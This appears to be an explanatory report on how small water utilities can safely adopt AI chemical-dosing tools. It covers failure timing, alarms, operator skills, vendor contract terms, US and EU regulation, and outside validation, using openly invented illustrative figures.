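Suppose the tool also controls chlorine, and the integrator set no lower limit. At 2 a.m. it cuts the dose, and water starts entering the storage tank with 0.10 milligrams of chlorine per litre instead of the usual 0.80. (These figures are invented.) Pennsylvania requires at least 0.20 milligrams per litre where water enters the pipe network, according to the Pennsylvania Bulletin, the state's official gazette.

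The tank holds 200 cubic metres, and 50 cubic metres flow through it each hour. If water left in the order it entered, the weak water would take four hours to reach the outlet, giving the operators until 6 a.m. In a real tank, some water flows quickly from inlet to outlet while water in the corners hardly moves. If half the volume sits still, the operators have about two hours, until 4 a.m. In a perfectly mixed tank, a tenth of the newly arrived water would leave within 25 minutes, though well diluted.

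Suppose an alarm reaches an operator's phone after 30 minutes, the drive takes 60 and finding the fault takes another 60. The operator finds the fault at 4:30. In theory, that leaves an hour and a half to spare, but if the tank has the short cut, weak water has already been flowing to the town for half an hour.

By 4:30 the plant has made 125 cubic metres of under-chlorinated water, and correcting the dose doesn't treat what is still in the tank. The operator also has to add chlorine to the tank by hand or stop the tank from supplying the town.

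| What happens | Fault found | Weak water sent out by then, four-hour tank | Weak water sent out by then, two-hour tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm reaches a phone at 2:30 | 4:30 | None | 25 cubic metres |
| An operator first sees the alarm at 7:00 | 8:00 | 100 cubic metres | 200 cubic metres |
| The controller stops the plant at 2:30, and an operator arrives at 7:00 | 8:00 | 25 cubic metres | 25 cubic metres |

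The position of the chlorine meter matters almost as much as the alarm. A 2:30 alarm is possible only if the meter measures water on its way into the tank. If the plant's only meter is at the outlet, the alarm can't sound until under-chlorinated water is leaving the tank. The drive and the diagnosis then take two hours, during which the town receives 100 cubic metres of that water.

These times all assume that the town draws water as fast as the plant can make it. On a quiet night, with the town using 25 cubic metres an hour, water would take twice as long to pass through the tank. The operator woken at 2:30 would be in time even with the short cut, but with only an hour and a half to spare. An operator who first saw the alarm at 7 a.m. would still be too late.

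The biggest improvement comes from stopping the plant before diagnosing the fault. A 2018 Pennsylvania rule requires surface water treatment plants that aren't continuously staffed to have alarms and be able to shut themselves down. The Pennsylvania Bulletin's *Safe Drinking Water; General Update and Fees* (2018) estimates the cost at $8,860 to $11,980 per plant, plus $600 a year for maintenance. The upfront cost is less than the $12,700 a year that the hypothetical plant would save on chemicals at Akron's reported rate.

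After a shutdown, the tank begins to empty, so somebody still has to come. If the tank was full at 2:30, it runs dry at 6:30 with the town drawing 50 cubic metres an hour, or at 10:30 with the town drawing 25. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* allows unattended operation only where an engineering analysis shows enough storage to allow time to respond to a problem and resolve it. On these figures, the invented plant would have trouble meeting that requirement without automatic shutdown and an alarm that wakes somebody up.

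An operator who could log in from home might restore the chlorine setting by 2:40, but this requires an inbound connection like those that attackers exploited in July 2026. When Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, officials disconnected the equipment from the cellular network and ran it manually, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). Remote access helps with most overnight problems, but a plan that depends on it would fail in an attack like this one.

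Alarms fail too. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Drinking Water News* (2026) warns that a power cut or a software update can reset or disable them, and that someone can change a set point by accident. The Pennsylvania Code's *Facilities operation* therefore requires utilities to test alarms and shutdowns at least once a quarter. An alarm that breaks at a random moment between quarterly tests goes unnoticed for six and a half weeks on average. A weekly test call to the operator's phone would cut the average to half a week.

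When the equipment fails, the utility must keep the plant adequately staffed until the equipment works again, and normally has five working days to repair it. If this meant having someone at the hypothetical plant from 5 p.m. to 7 a.m. for five nights, it would add 70 hours to the 80 its two operators already work in a week.

### Keeping the skill to run by hand

CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection similarly says that automation in general can make operators complacent if they leave all the monitoring to it. Neither document measures how quickly skills fade or cites a study that does. The students in Manzey's study kept their diagnostic skill, but they had used the aid for only two hours.

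Crews in Minot and in Minnesota mostly kept the water flowing during the cyberattacks of 2026, which is somewhat encouraging. But choosing a dose is a different skill from working the pumps. Operators practise working the pumps whenever the power fails or a controller sticks. They learn to choose a dose for muddy water only by doing it, and the tool takes away most of the opportunities. If the invented plant's river has twelve storms a year, each operator might set the dose in six of them without the tool. An operator hired after the tool took over would then have 18 fewer storms of practice than a colleague hired three years before it did.

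Wait time between storms also makes ordinary practice sessions less useful than they sound.

Four drills a year on random days would coincide with one of the twelve storms only about once in eight years. The operators could instead stir river mud into buckets of intake water and run jar tests on the mixture. The imitation is rough, because a real storm also brings dissolved plant matter, but it is closer to storm conditions than another drill on a calm morning.

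Official advice favours drills. The Pennsylvania regulator suggests pretending someone has changed the alarm set points, to make sure operators know the correct ones. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director quoted by ASIS International, wants federal money for manual controls and "regularly exercised response plans". None of these sources compares operators who drilled with those who didn't, so it is hard to say how often a plant should run drills.

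For the invented plant, a sensible drill might take two hours each quarter:

1. Unplug the vendor's gateway and see whether the controller returns to the old rule after ten minutes.
2. Switch the coagulant pump to hand, and time how fast it empties a measuring cylinder.
3. Choose a dose with a jar test, and run the plant on it for an hour.
4. Switch the pump back to auto, and have an operator return control to the tool.

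This takes 16 hours a year with both operators present, compared with about 325 for the daily jar tests and the weekly log. It tests the equipment as well as the people. If an operator's password doesn't work, the operator finds out during working hours, when the integrator can be reached. Once a year, someone could also trigger the alarm at 2 a.m. and time the response, because the 30 minutes for the alarm and the hour for the drive are only guesses.

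### When the override is the mistake

An override can make things worse. An operator woken by a low-chlorine alarm might raise the dose when the real fault is a dirty chlorine meter, and the town's water would smell strongly of chlorine. An operator who distrusts a correct coagulant dose of 36 milligrams per liter on a cold morning might cut it to 30. Or someone might leave the pump in manual mode after a repair, and it would still be feeding 30 when the next storm requires 55.

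Suppose the tool sets 1,000 doses and gets 20 wrong. The operators override 16 of those 20, but they also override 5% of the 980 correct doses, or 49. About three-quarters of their overrides are then mistakes, and the plant ends up with 53 wrong doses instead of 20.

The count exaggerates the harm, because the errors aren't equally serious. If the 16 would have let germs through the filter and the 49 were a few milligrams off, the overrides were well worth making. A jar test before each override would prevent most of the 49, but few operators will spend most of an hour on one at 3 a.m. At night, the override should put the plant on the old rule or shut it down, so that a tired operator doesn't have to choose a new dose.

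The integrator can also wire the pump's switch to the controller so that an alarm sounds if the pump is still under manual control after twelve hours. An alarm is better than automatically returning control to the tool, which might still be faulty.

### Is a limited tool riskier than the old rule?

Unattended plants already run on simple automation every night. Several states don't allow this for plants that filter surface water, but Pennsylvania's regulators called alarms and shutdowns "a reasonable alternative" to having a certified operator present at all times, according to the Pennsylvania Bulletin. A dirty meter can cause the old rule to set the wrong dose, just as it can with the tool. And on a cold night when the river water needs 36 milligrams, the rule gives 30 for all 14 unattended hours, while the tool may get the dose right. Someone who accepts the rule could reasonably doubt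 that a tool that can't stray more than 10 milligrams from it is so dangerous.

The added risk is probably small for a tool with good limits. It can be smaller still with chlorine, because the integrator can let the tool raise the dose at night but never lower it below the usual setting. The tool then couldn't cause the 2 a.m. failure. A worn pump or a weak batch of chlorine still could, so the plant needs the meter and the automatic shutdown with or without the tool.

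Unlike the tool, the rule stays the same until someone edits it. Before a Wisconsin plant that treats surface water can run unattended, the utility has to demonstrate its operation under SCADA for six months and give the state a list of the alarms from that period. The Wisconsin Administrative Code doesn't mention models or retraining. If the vendor retrains the model every January, the plant will soon be running on a version that nobody demonstrated, and repeating the demonstration after each update would take half of every year. The limits in the controller don't change when the vendor retrains the model, so they are a better safeguard than a demonstration of last year's version.

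CISA is more cautious and advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision. The invented plant could follow this advice and still get much of the tool's benefit. At five each evening, an operator would compare the tool's dose with the old rule's. If the tool's dose is 36 and the rule's is 30, and the operator agrees with the tool, they raise the rule's starting figure from 20 to 26 and disconnect the tool for the night. The river's temperature changes slowly, so that correction should hold until morning. If a storm arrives at 2 a.m. and turbidity reaches 80, the rule automatically raises the dose to 61.

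## What can a small utility require of its vendor, by contract or by law?

A small American utility can require little more of its vendor than the vendor agrees to in the contract. Federal drinking water law puts its duties on utilities, not on the companies that sell them software. European law regulates those companies, but it probably won't cover the tools that most small utilities buy. The best time to negotiate is before signing, while the utility can still easily do without the tool.

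### What CISA advises utilities to demand

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published the most relevant official guidance in December 2025. It covers AI in all kinds of industrial equipment. The guidance is voluntary, so vendors don't have to accept anything in it, but a utility with two operators and no lawyer can use it as a ready-made list of reasonable requests.

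The agencies first advise owners to ask whether an established technology would do the job without AI. The guidance, which the US National Security Agency co-wrote (NSA, 2025), recommends adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The decision is close at the invented plant, because a $6,000 subscription would cut the chemical saving estimated earlier from $39 to about $21 for each hour operators spend checking the tool.

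If the plant goes ahead, it could put six of CISA's requests to the vendor.

| What to ask for | What two operators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Details of every AI feature in the product | Keep a one-page list, so that they know which equipment contains a model |
| A list of the product's software components, and where the model runs | File it, and send it to the integrator when someone reports a flaw in a component |
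| Notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice | Stop using the tool, or run a jar test before accepting a dose |
| A policy on how the vendor uses and stores the plant's data | Agree to it, but not check that the vendor follows it |
| Operation on site or without constant internet access | Keep the tool during an outage, if someone maintains the computer it runs on |
| The ability to switch AI features off | Test the switch in ten minutes |

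The most valuable item is probably the requirement that the vendor notify customers when it discovers that its model can give bad advice, because the utility has nothing to do until the vendor calls. Software companies already send such notices about security flaws, and CISA wants AI vendors to do the same for bad advice. If the tool mishandles cold water at one plant, the other 39 plants using it could hear about the problem before their own water gets that cold.

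Limits on data use are harder to set. CISA notes that owners may not want vendors to train AI on their operational data, but a dosing model can't learn how a river behaves without the plant's readings. A small utility has little reason to keep its turbidity readings secret. Network diagrams and controller logic are more sensitive, since CISA says such documents are highly valuable to attackers and stay useful for a long time. The invented plant could share the readings and withhold the diagrams. Even if the readings are later deleted, a model trained on them may retain some of the information.

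Running the tool on site would protect it from the kind of outage that hit CUSI's customers, but someone would have to update and repair the computer. A utility with two operators would probably rely on the vendor to do this, either in person or remotely. A hosted tool with a good fallback at the plant seems the better choice for most small utilities.

### The staff that the guidance assumes

CISA's advice on governance is harder for a small utility to carry out. It calls for commitment from the chief executive and the chief information security officer, and for help from cybersecurity staff and specialists in industrial equipment, IT and AI. It also recommends regular audits, performance measures, review meetings with the vendor, and tests on separate equipment before the tool is used at the plant. Contributors included BP, Cisco, several security companies and unnamed Australian infrastructure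 organisations. An oil company can staff all of this, but at the invented plant the chief executive might be a part-time town manager, and the two operators would have to fill all the other roles.

Even a modest version takes time. If the operators spent a day each quarter on an audit, two hours a month meeting with the vendor and two days a year updating the emergency plan, they would add 72 hours to the 325 they already spend each year on jar tests and the log. The total would be nearly 10% of their working year.

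A small utility could get much of the benefit from two documents. The first would say who is responsible for what, as CISA recommends. If the gateway multiplies the turbidity reading by ten, the vendor that specified it and the integrator that installed it can blame each other. A page that makes one company responsible for the gateway, one for the model and one person for the meter would settle most such disputes in advance.

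The second would specify when to stop using the tool. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. The invented plant might switch the tool off if its dose differs from the jar test's by more than 5 milligrams per litre on three days in any fortnight. Writing the threshold down beforehand helps because operators who have used a tool for a year may keep finding reasons not to switch it off.

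Small utilities can also do without separate test equipment, because CISA accepts that owners may instead work with vendors to understand the tests the vendors have run. The hypothetical plant could ask for results from the vendor's coldest and muddiest sites, though it would have to trust the vendor to report them accurately.

### Specimen terms

The following terms are promises a vendor could sign, based on CISA's advice and the problems described earlier. They are written for the invented plant and use invented numbers, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to state law.

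1. *Trial.* The tool runs for a year without affecting the pump. The vendor compares its recommendations with the operators' jar tests and hands over all the results, including the worst. If the tool misses the jar test by more than 5 milligrams per litre in two or more storms, the utility can leave without paying.
2. *Changes.* The vendor gives 14 days' notice before changing the model or the rules that decide which doses appear on the screen. It first runs the new version on the plant's readings from the past year and lists every day on which the two versions differ by more than 5 milligrams. The operators can keep the old version for 60 days.
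3. *Warnings.* If the vendor learns that the tool may give bad advice, at this plant or any other, it telephones an operator within 24 hours. It does the same if someone breaks into its systems.
4. *Data.* The utility owns its readings. Each month the vendor sends a complete copy in a plain file, with a key explaining the columns.
5. *Logs.* For every recommendation, the vendor records the time, the readings used, the model version and the dose displayed. It keeps these records for three years, and the utility can download them.
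6. *Control.* Operators can switch the tool off at the plant without the vendor's help and without losing alarms or other features.
7. *Exit.* The utility can leave with 90 days' notice. The vendor gives a year's notice before withdrawing the product and raises the price by no more than 3% a year. When the contract ends, it hands over a final copy of the data and removes any modem it installed.
8. *Liability.* The vendor pays for losses caused by its own failures, up to an agreed limit, and carries insurance to cover them.

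The trial's pass mark, which allows one miss, is a compromise. In a year with the usual twelve storms, a good tool that misses in 2% of storms would pass 98% of the time, and a poor one that misses in 20% would pass 27% of the time. Failing the tool for a single miss would catch the poor one more often, but it would also reject the good one 22% of the time. With either pass mark, the operators need to run a jar test in every storm so that they have a result to compare with the tool's.

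The term on changes gives the operators something they can review, such as a list of nine days last February on which the new version would have added 8 milligrams less coagulant. They can look up how the water turned out on those days. If the vendor told them only that it had improved the model, they would have nothing to check.

With each price rise limited to 3%, a $6,000 subscription costs about $7,160 after six rises, about half of what it reached in the earlier example.

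### What a vendor is likely to accept

A town paying $6,000 a year can't expect a vendor to rewrite its contract. Ten hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour would cost the town half a year's subscription, and the vendor would spend about as much on its own lawyer. Utilities that buy together could split the legal fees and offer the vendor a larger account.

A small utility acting alone should concentrate on terms that the vendor can meet for all its customers together. Once a vendor has built a monthly export, a log and an on-screen version number, providing them to one more plant costs almost nothing. Telephoning forty plants takes an afternoon. Running the tool on site is much more expensive, since each plant needs its own computer. The cost of keeping old versions available is in between, because the vendor has to maintain two models for up to 60 days after every update.

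The utility's main bargaining power is its ability to refuse a contract. If the old dosing rule still works and the operators still run jar tests, the board can turn down bad terms and lose only the possible savings. Three years later, with a new operator who has never set a dose alone, the board might feel it has to accept whatever terms the vendor offers.

A utility can protect itself in some ways without the vendor's agreement. The operators can write down each morning's recommendation, and the integrator can set SCADA to keep its own copy of every reading. These records wouldn't show whether the model version had changed, but they would give the plant most of the data it needs for a weekly review or to give a new vendor.

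### Who pays for a bad dose

No contract can transfer the utility's responsibility for safe water to the vendor. It can only decide who bears some of the cost afterwards.

Suppose a bad recommendation leads to cloudy water, a boil-water notice, extra tests and several nights of overtime that together cost $40,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the vendor pays at most $6,000. The town must pay at least $34,000, or about $14 per resident.

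Getting even the $6,000 may be difficult. With an advisory tool, the vendor can argue that the operator made the decision, and Pennsylvania's rule that an operator must make all process decisions would support that argument. The vendor could also blame a dirty turbidity meter, which the utility was responsible for cleaning. With a closed-loop tool, the vendor would find it harder to blame the operator but might still point out that the utility chose the controller's limits. The logs would settle many of these disputes because they record which reading the model used and what it recommended. Without them, the town would have to reconstruct a night's events from memory.

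A liability limit of $50,000 per customer, backed by insurance, is worth more to a utility than unlimited liability from a small vendor with no assets. The vendor would pass on the cost of the insurance, but without it the utility might not be paid at all. A vendor with forty customers, each paying $6,000 a year, has annual revenue of $240,000. If a faulty update affected all forty on the same night and each lost $40,000, the vendor would owe $1.6 million. It would probably go bankrupt, and the utilities would lose both the money and the tool.

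The town could also tie payment to failures that are easy to prove. Dated records are enough to show that the vendor changed the model without notice, or knew about the cold-water fault for a week and didn't call, while showing that a model was defective might take an expert witness. A vendor may accept a higher limit for these failures because it can avoid them.

### What American law adds

Since 2018, federal law has required community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience and prepare an emergency response plan. The assessment must cover "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", according to the Congressional Research Service. The utility certifies to EPA that it has done both, then reviews them every five years. A dosing tool that can change settings seems to be covered, so a utility serving 4,000 people would have good reason to ask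 its vendor what happens when the tool fails.

The assessment and the plan are voluntary for systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, which include the invented plant and about 40,000 real systems. Congress required them only of larger systems because a disruption there would affect more people, and because those systems can more easily afford security specialists and new technology.

In March 2023, EPA issued a memorandum requiring states to evaluate the cybersecurity of operating equipment during sanitary surveys, the inspections of a water system's equipment and operation that normally take place every three years. Opponents challenged the memorandum in court, arguing that EPA had skipped the required procedure and exceeded its authority under the Safe Drinking Water Act. EPA withdrew it that October.

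EPA has since acknowledged the gap. After the Government Accountability Office recommended that EPA review its legal powers, the agency found that certain drinking water systems are not required to assess cybersecurity risks and that it has quite limited authority to change this, as Hinchman told Congress in May 2026.

The withdrawn memorandum would have helped with only part of the problem. An inspector might have found the vendor's forgotten modem, but a cybersecurity check wouldn't reveal that the model recommends too little coagulant in cold water. The bills before Congress in August 2026 have the same limitation. One would revise the assessment requirements and expand oversight of them. Another would have an independent organisation write and enforce cybersecurity standards for water systems, under EPA's supervision, much as one already does for electricity. Several water associations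 support that approach. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

State drinking water rules come closer to regulating the tool itself, but they do so by regulating the plant. Pennsylvania's rule on process decisions and Wisconsin's conditions for unattended operation apply whether a fixed rule or a model sets the dose. A utility can cite these requirements in negotiations and ask the vendor to promise that the tool won't stop the plant from meeting its state's rules. For example, if Wisconsin requires a manual override for every function, a vendor can't sell a tool there that doesn't support one.

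### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act regulates the vendor directly. It classes AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water. In the Act's terms, the vendor is the "provider" and the utility is the "deployer".

For a high-risk tool, the vendor has to manage risks throughout the product's life and train and test the model on data of suitable quality. It must also write technical documentation and clear instructions, and build the tool so that it keeps logs, people can oversee it, and it meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The utility has to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the tool performs. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the tool appears to present a risk, the utility has to suspend its use and inform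 the vendor and the authorities.

High-risk status would give a utility several of the specimen terms without negotiation. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for this category until 2 December 2027. A tool already in use by then stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether retraining the model every January would count. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which could matter to a town that runs its own waterworks.

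Few small utilities are likely to benefit even then. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a water tool is high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the utility using it as a critical entity. A government has little obvious reason to identify the utility of a town of 2,400. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) concludes that the same system falls outside the rules when the organisation using it has not been identified. A village could therefore buy the same dosing software as a city whose utility has been identified, but not get the same legal protections.

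It is also hard to tell whether a dosing tool is a safety component. The Commission's draft excludes tools that only inform people or improve efficiency, and a vendor could easily describe its product as a way to save chemicals. The draft's two water examples of high-risk AI, a pressure sensor in a monitoring system and a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, are not much like a dosing tool.

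The European Commission's electricity examples don't make clear which dosing tools are high-risk. A Commission web page describes a tool that warns grid operators of a likely outage and leaves the response to them, and the Commission doesn't consider it high-risk. By analogy, a tool that only recommends doses would be exempt, but one that adjusts them automatically might not be. The same page also covers tools that detect anomalies in grid data, and the draft classes one of these as high-risk but not another very similar one.

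The July 2026 law makes the exemption for efficiency tools less secure. Under it, a tool used solely for the non-safety aspects of optimisation is not a safety component, but a tool whose failure would endanger health is one. Too little coagulant is a health risk, so a closed-loop dosing tool could count as a safety component however the vendor describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) takes account of backup systems that would prevent the harm, so good limits in the plant's own controller might keep the tool out of the high-risk class. The guidelines state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

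A designated utility could take on the vendor's duties by accident. Under the Act, an organisation becomes a tool's provider if it changes the tool's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This could happen if a vendor sells a tool for daytime advice and the utility has its integrator connect it to the coagulant pump at night. The original vendor would normally have to help by handing over documentation and explaining the tool's known failures. Under the July 2026 law, it does not have that duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the tool into a high-risk system. A utility should check for such a statement before connecting a tool to a pump.

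European law requires vendors and utilities to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the tool is high-risk. They don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. For a village utility with two operators and a dosing tool, an afternoon spent learning what data the model was trained on and how it fails might be enough.

The Commission's draft also says that organisations may demand compliance with the high-risk requirements when they buy a tool, even if no government has designated them as critical. A vendor that already sells to large European cities will have written the documentation and built the logs, so a village could ask for the same version. An American town could do the same, but it would have to enforce the vendor's promise as a contract term.

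### Would more law help small utilities?

The case for more law is that small utilities can't get these protections themselves, because they have no lawyer, little money to offer and no way to inspect a vendor's model. A legal duty to warn customers about known faults would protect towns even if they forgot to ask for it or were refused.

The case against a legal duty is strongest when the duty falls on the utility. EPA reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023, all serving more than 3,300 people, were violating basic requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. EPA may have chosen to inspect systems it already suspected, so the overall rate could be lower. Still, if systems with more staff struggle with this paperwork, extending the requirements to 40,000 smaller systems would probably produce many more violations and hastily written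 plans. Hinchman notes that spending on cybersecurity already competes with spending on clean water.

Congress hasn't given the smallest systems money to carry out these duties either. Since the 2023 financial year, it has funded resilience grants for systems serving 10,000 or more people. It also authorised cybersecurity assistance for systems of every size but, according to the Congressional Research Service, has not specified any funds for it.

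Putting the duty on vendors avoids much of this, because there are far fewer of them, but they would still pass the cost on to their customers. If compliance costs $100,000 a year, a vendor with 1,000 customers would need an extra $100 from each. A vendor serving forty small towns would need $2,500 from each, which would raise a $6,000 subscription by more than 40%. Such a rule could drive out the vendors that specialise in small plants. The EU has tried to reduce the burden with simplified documentation for small companies, but the technical standards meant to help vendors comply are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

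A short list of vendor duties would be much cheaper than the full European set. The best candidates cost little per customer: a warning when the tool may give bad advice, notice before the model changes, a log, and a usable copy of the data. These would give a utility with two busy operators a fair chance of finding out when the tool doesn't work on its river, though they wouldn't prove that it does.

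## Who could check the tools for utilities too small to do it themselves?

In Massachusetts, a utility needs the state's approval to rely on a machine-learning model to identify lead pipes. This is the clearest case of an outside body checking such tools for utilities that can't do it alone. Nobody appears to do the same for dosing tools. Even with a good contract, the two operators at the invented plant would receive the vendor's test results, a log and a notice of every change, and someone would still have to evaluate them.

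| Who could check | Who pays | What they do now | Known reviews of machine-learning tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting specialists | Federal and state programmes | Solve treatment problems, stand in for missing operators | None |
| State agencies | State and federal governments | Approve and inspect plants | Models that predict lead pipes |
| Universities | Mostly grants | Train staff, advise on finances | Research, but no routine reviews |
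| Cybersecurity volunteers | Donors | Secure equipment, write emergency plans | None |
| A reviewer shared by neighbours | The utilities, or a grant | Little on record | None |
| Contract operators | The utility | Run several small plants each | None |
| A larger company or merged utility | Customers, through their bills | Own and run many plants | None at small plants |

### Specialists who visit

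Circuit riders are experienced water staff who travel between small utilities, helping with treatment, regulations and loan applications. In May, the U.S. Department of Agriculture awarded the National Rural Water Association (NRWA) a new five-year contract to provide them in all 50 states and Puerto Rico (USDA, 2026).

Hill, who sits on the NRWA's board, told Congress about Hodges, Alabama, a town of roughly 2,400. A car accident seriously injured the superintendent, and nobody left in the town knew how to run the water system. A specialist from the state rural water association arrived within an hour, and the association provided a temporary operator. Hodges never lost service or violated its permit. A temporary operator who found a dosing tool at the plant would have to decide within hours whether to trust it, so a one-page note on the tool and the old dosing rule would be very useful.

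The Hodges case is a single success, described by an official of the association that wants the funding to continue. Better evidence is scarce. When Kayser, Moomaw and colleagues (2014) studied circuit riders in El Salvador, they knew of no earlier rigorous study in any country. They compared 60 randomly selected communities, some with riders and some without, and reported better water quality and better-run systems where the riders worked. The communities with riders may have been better organised to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

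American programmes often measure how many places they reach. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Environmental Finance Centers Providing Water Infrastructure Technical Assistance* (2026) found that six of eight centres working in the Southeast beat their first-year target for the number of communities helped, but a centre could meet that target without preventing any violations.

Most visits are also too short to validate a dosing tool. Oregon funds a circuit rider service from the 2% of federal drinking water loan money that states may spend on helping small systems. According to the engineers Wadlington and Vaage, the service can handle 150 or more requests a year, each taking less than 10 hours. That is long enough to find a dirty meter or a worn pump, but not to follow a tool through a season of storms. For utilities in trouble, ERG's *Helping Small Communities Improve Their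 SDWA and CWA Compliance* describes EPA advisers who support a system for up to 18 months. An adviser who stayed that long would see at least one full year of river conditions.

### What the current money buys

Very little of the public money for small utilities is meant for checking software. In March 2026, EPA launched an initiative called Real Water Technical Assistance. The law firm Nossaman quotes the agency's plan to concentrate on "tried-and-true services" such as engineering, operational support and financial management. In July, EPA (2026) announced the initiative's grants for small systems:

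- $14.58 million to the Rural Community Assistance Partnership, for training operators, managers and boards and dealing with compliance failures
- $9.1 million to the NRWA, for troubleshooting, rate-setting and asset management
- $7.02 million to a centre at the University of New Mexico, for financial planning, lead pipe inventories and training on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals

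The total is about $680 for each of the country's roughly 45,000 small community water systems, and the grants must also cover wastewater systems and private wells. Troubleshooting could still catch a bad tool by accident. A specialist investigating cloudy filtered water will probably run a jar test, which would show that the tool's recommended dose is wrong.

States have similar priorities. MPC (2024), a planning nonprofit in Chicago, reviewed all 50 states and found four common kinds of support: helping small systems, financing before construction, helping replace lead pipes, and offering assistance to utilities before they ask.

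Congress created a grant programme for advanced technologies in 2021 but, as with the cybersecurity assistance, hasn't specified any money for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The grants might pay for independent trials of a dosing tool, or they might just help utilities buy more tools. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would provide $32.5 million a year for circuit riders, including $7.5 million reserved for cybersecurity. In *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026), a former White House official asks for $25 million a year for riders who specialise in cybersecurity. Neither proposal has become law, and neither would pay anyone to check a dosing model.

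Hill worries that EPA is dividing its assistance money among too many organisations, some with no experience of running rural utilities. The NRWA has a stake in this because it competes for that money. But GAO's *Rural Water Infrastructure* (2026), a study of rural communities that have no water utility, supports part of the complaint. GAO found that EPA gives its assistance providers no guidance to ensure that they understand local capacity and use local knowledge. An adviser who had never seen the invented plant's river could easily approve a tool that works on most other rivers but not on that one.

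### Training someone who will stay

Apprenticeships could help with the checks an operator has to do every day. The NRWA's programme takes two years and combines 4,000 hours of paid work with 288 hours of instruction. By the end of 2025, according to Hill, more than 519 people had completed it and over 687 were enrolled. Those graduates would fill about 5% of one year's 10,700 openings for water and wastewater operators.

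The utility still has to find money for wages while an apprentice learns from the veteran. Federal grants can pay for some of the training, and Pham describes a programme that funds apprenticeships and partnerships between utilities and colleges.

Short courses are cheaper. The Water Environment Federation's *Water-AI Nexus™ Releases New Insight Report* (2026) announced an introductory online AI course for water staff. A course like this could teach an operator what to ask a vendor, but it can't show whether a particular tool works in cold, muddy water.

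### How Massachusetts checks lead pipe models

State agencies have the authority that visiting specialists lack, because they can refuse to accept a tool's results. The procedure in MassDEP's *Statistical and Predictive Modeling Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2025), from the state's environmental regulator, works like this for a machine-learning model:

1. The utility first identifies as many pipes as it can from its records. MassDEP considers predictive modelling a last resort.
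2. It asks for written approval before starting work on the model.
3. It trains the model on 80% of the pipes whose material it knows and tests it on the other 20%. It can't borrow data from another utility.
4. It lists a pipe as lead if the model gives at least an 80% chance of lead, and as free of lead if the chance is 15% or lower. Pipes in between stay unknown.
5. It sends MassDEP a report on how it built the model and how well the model did.
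6. It keeps checking predictions as crews dig. If more than 5% turn out wrong, MassDEP may return every predicted pipe to "unknown".

MassDEP's review continues after it first approves an inventory. In September 2025, it barred utilities from including pipes installed after 1986 in the sample behind a model, because those pipes are clearly not lead and can skew the sample. MassDEP's *Reminders of Statistical Analysis Requirements* (2026) reports that staff then rechecked the inventories they had already approved, and all of them met the new requirement. A utility with two operators would struggle to discover a flaw like this, let alone recheck other utilities' inventories.

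The procedure can miss lead pipes. A utility may list 200 homes as free of lead when a model gives each a 10% chance of having lead pipes. If the model is exactly right, 20 of those homes have them. Small utilities may also be unable to use a model. A town that finds a few lead pipes can no longer assume that its other pipes are safe, but it may have too few lead pipes to train a model, a situation MassDEP calls being in "limbo".

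Other states accept such models too. Water Finance & Management's *From Inventory to Action* counts at least 34 with guidance that allows statistical or predictive methods, though they may not all examine each model as closely as Massachusetts does. EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026) urges utilities to use models, including ones with AI, and state regulators to allow them.

### Approving a method once and testing it everywhere

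EPA regulates drinking water directly in Wyoming and on tribal lands in the surrounding region. It has approved a simple statistical method there in advance, so that each utility doesn't have to invent one. According to EPA's *Lead and Copper Rule Service Line Inventory and Replacement Policy* (2025), the utility picks service lines at random and inspects each at two points. It must inspect enough lines for 95% confidence with a 5% margin of error.

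For *N* service lines, the standard formula for that precision gives a sample of about 384 / (1 + 383/*N*). Suppose the invented town has 800 lines, all of unknown material. It must inspect 260 of them, about a third. A city with 32,000 lines must inspect only 380, just over 1%. Forty such towns have as many lines as the city, but they must make 10,400 inspections in total. If the towns share a method, they don't each have to design one, but they still have to do all the inspections.

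The same division of labour could work for dosing tools, with a state agency examining the vendor's tool and each plant testing it on its own river. The local tests would be harder than checking what a pipe is made of, which a crew can do once by exposing it. A dose that worked in June may be wrong in a January storm, and the vendor may have retrained the model in between.

State inspections would be a natural place to start. In August, EPA (2026) published a voluntary checklist to help state inspectors spot problems that could eventually interrupt service. A state could add questions about which equipment contains a model, when an operator last compared the model's output with a jar test, and whether the plant can run without it. With a visit every three years and a new model each January, the inspector would see only one version in three, and so would learn more about the plant's habits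 than about the model.

### The forty-hour example

Suppose validating the invented plant's dosing tool takes 40 hours a year. A specialist reads the vendor's test results, reviews every change to the model and compares the recommended doses with the plant's jar tests. With 1,600 working hours a year, one specialist can serve 40 utilities. If the specialist costs $120,000 a year including travel, each utility's share is $3,000, or half of its $6,000 subscription. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

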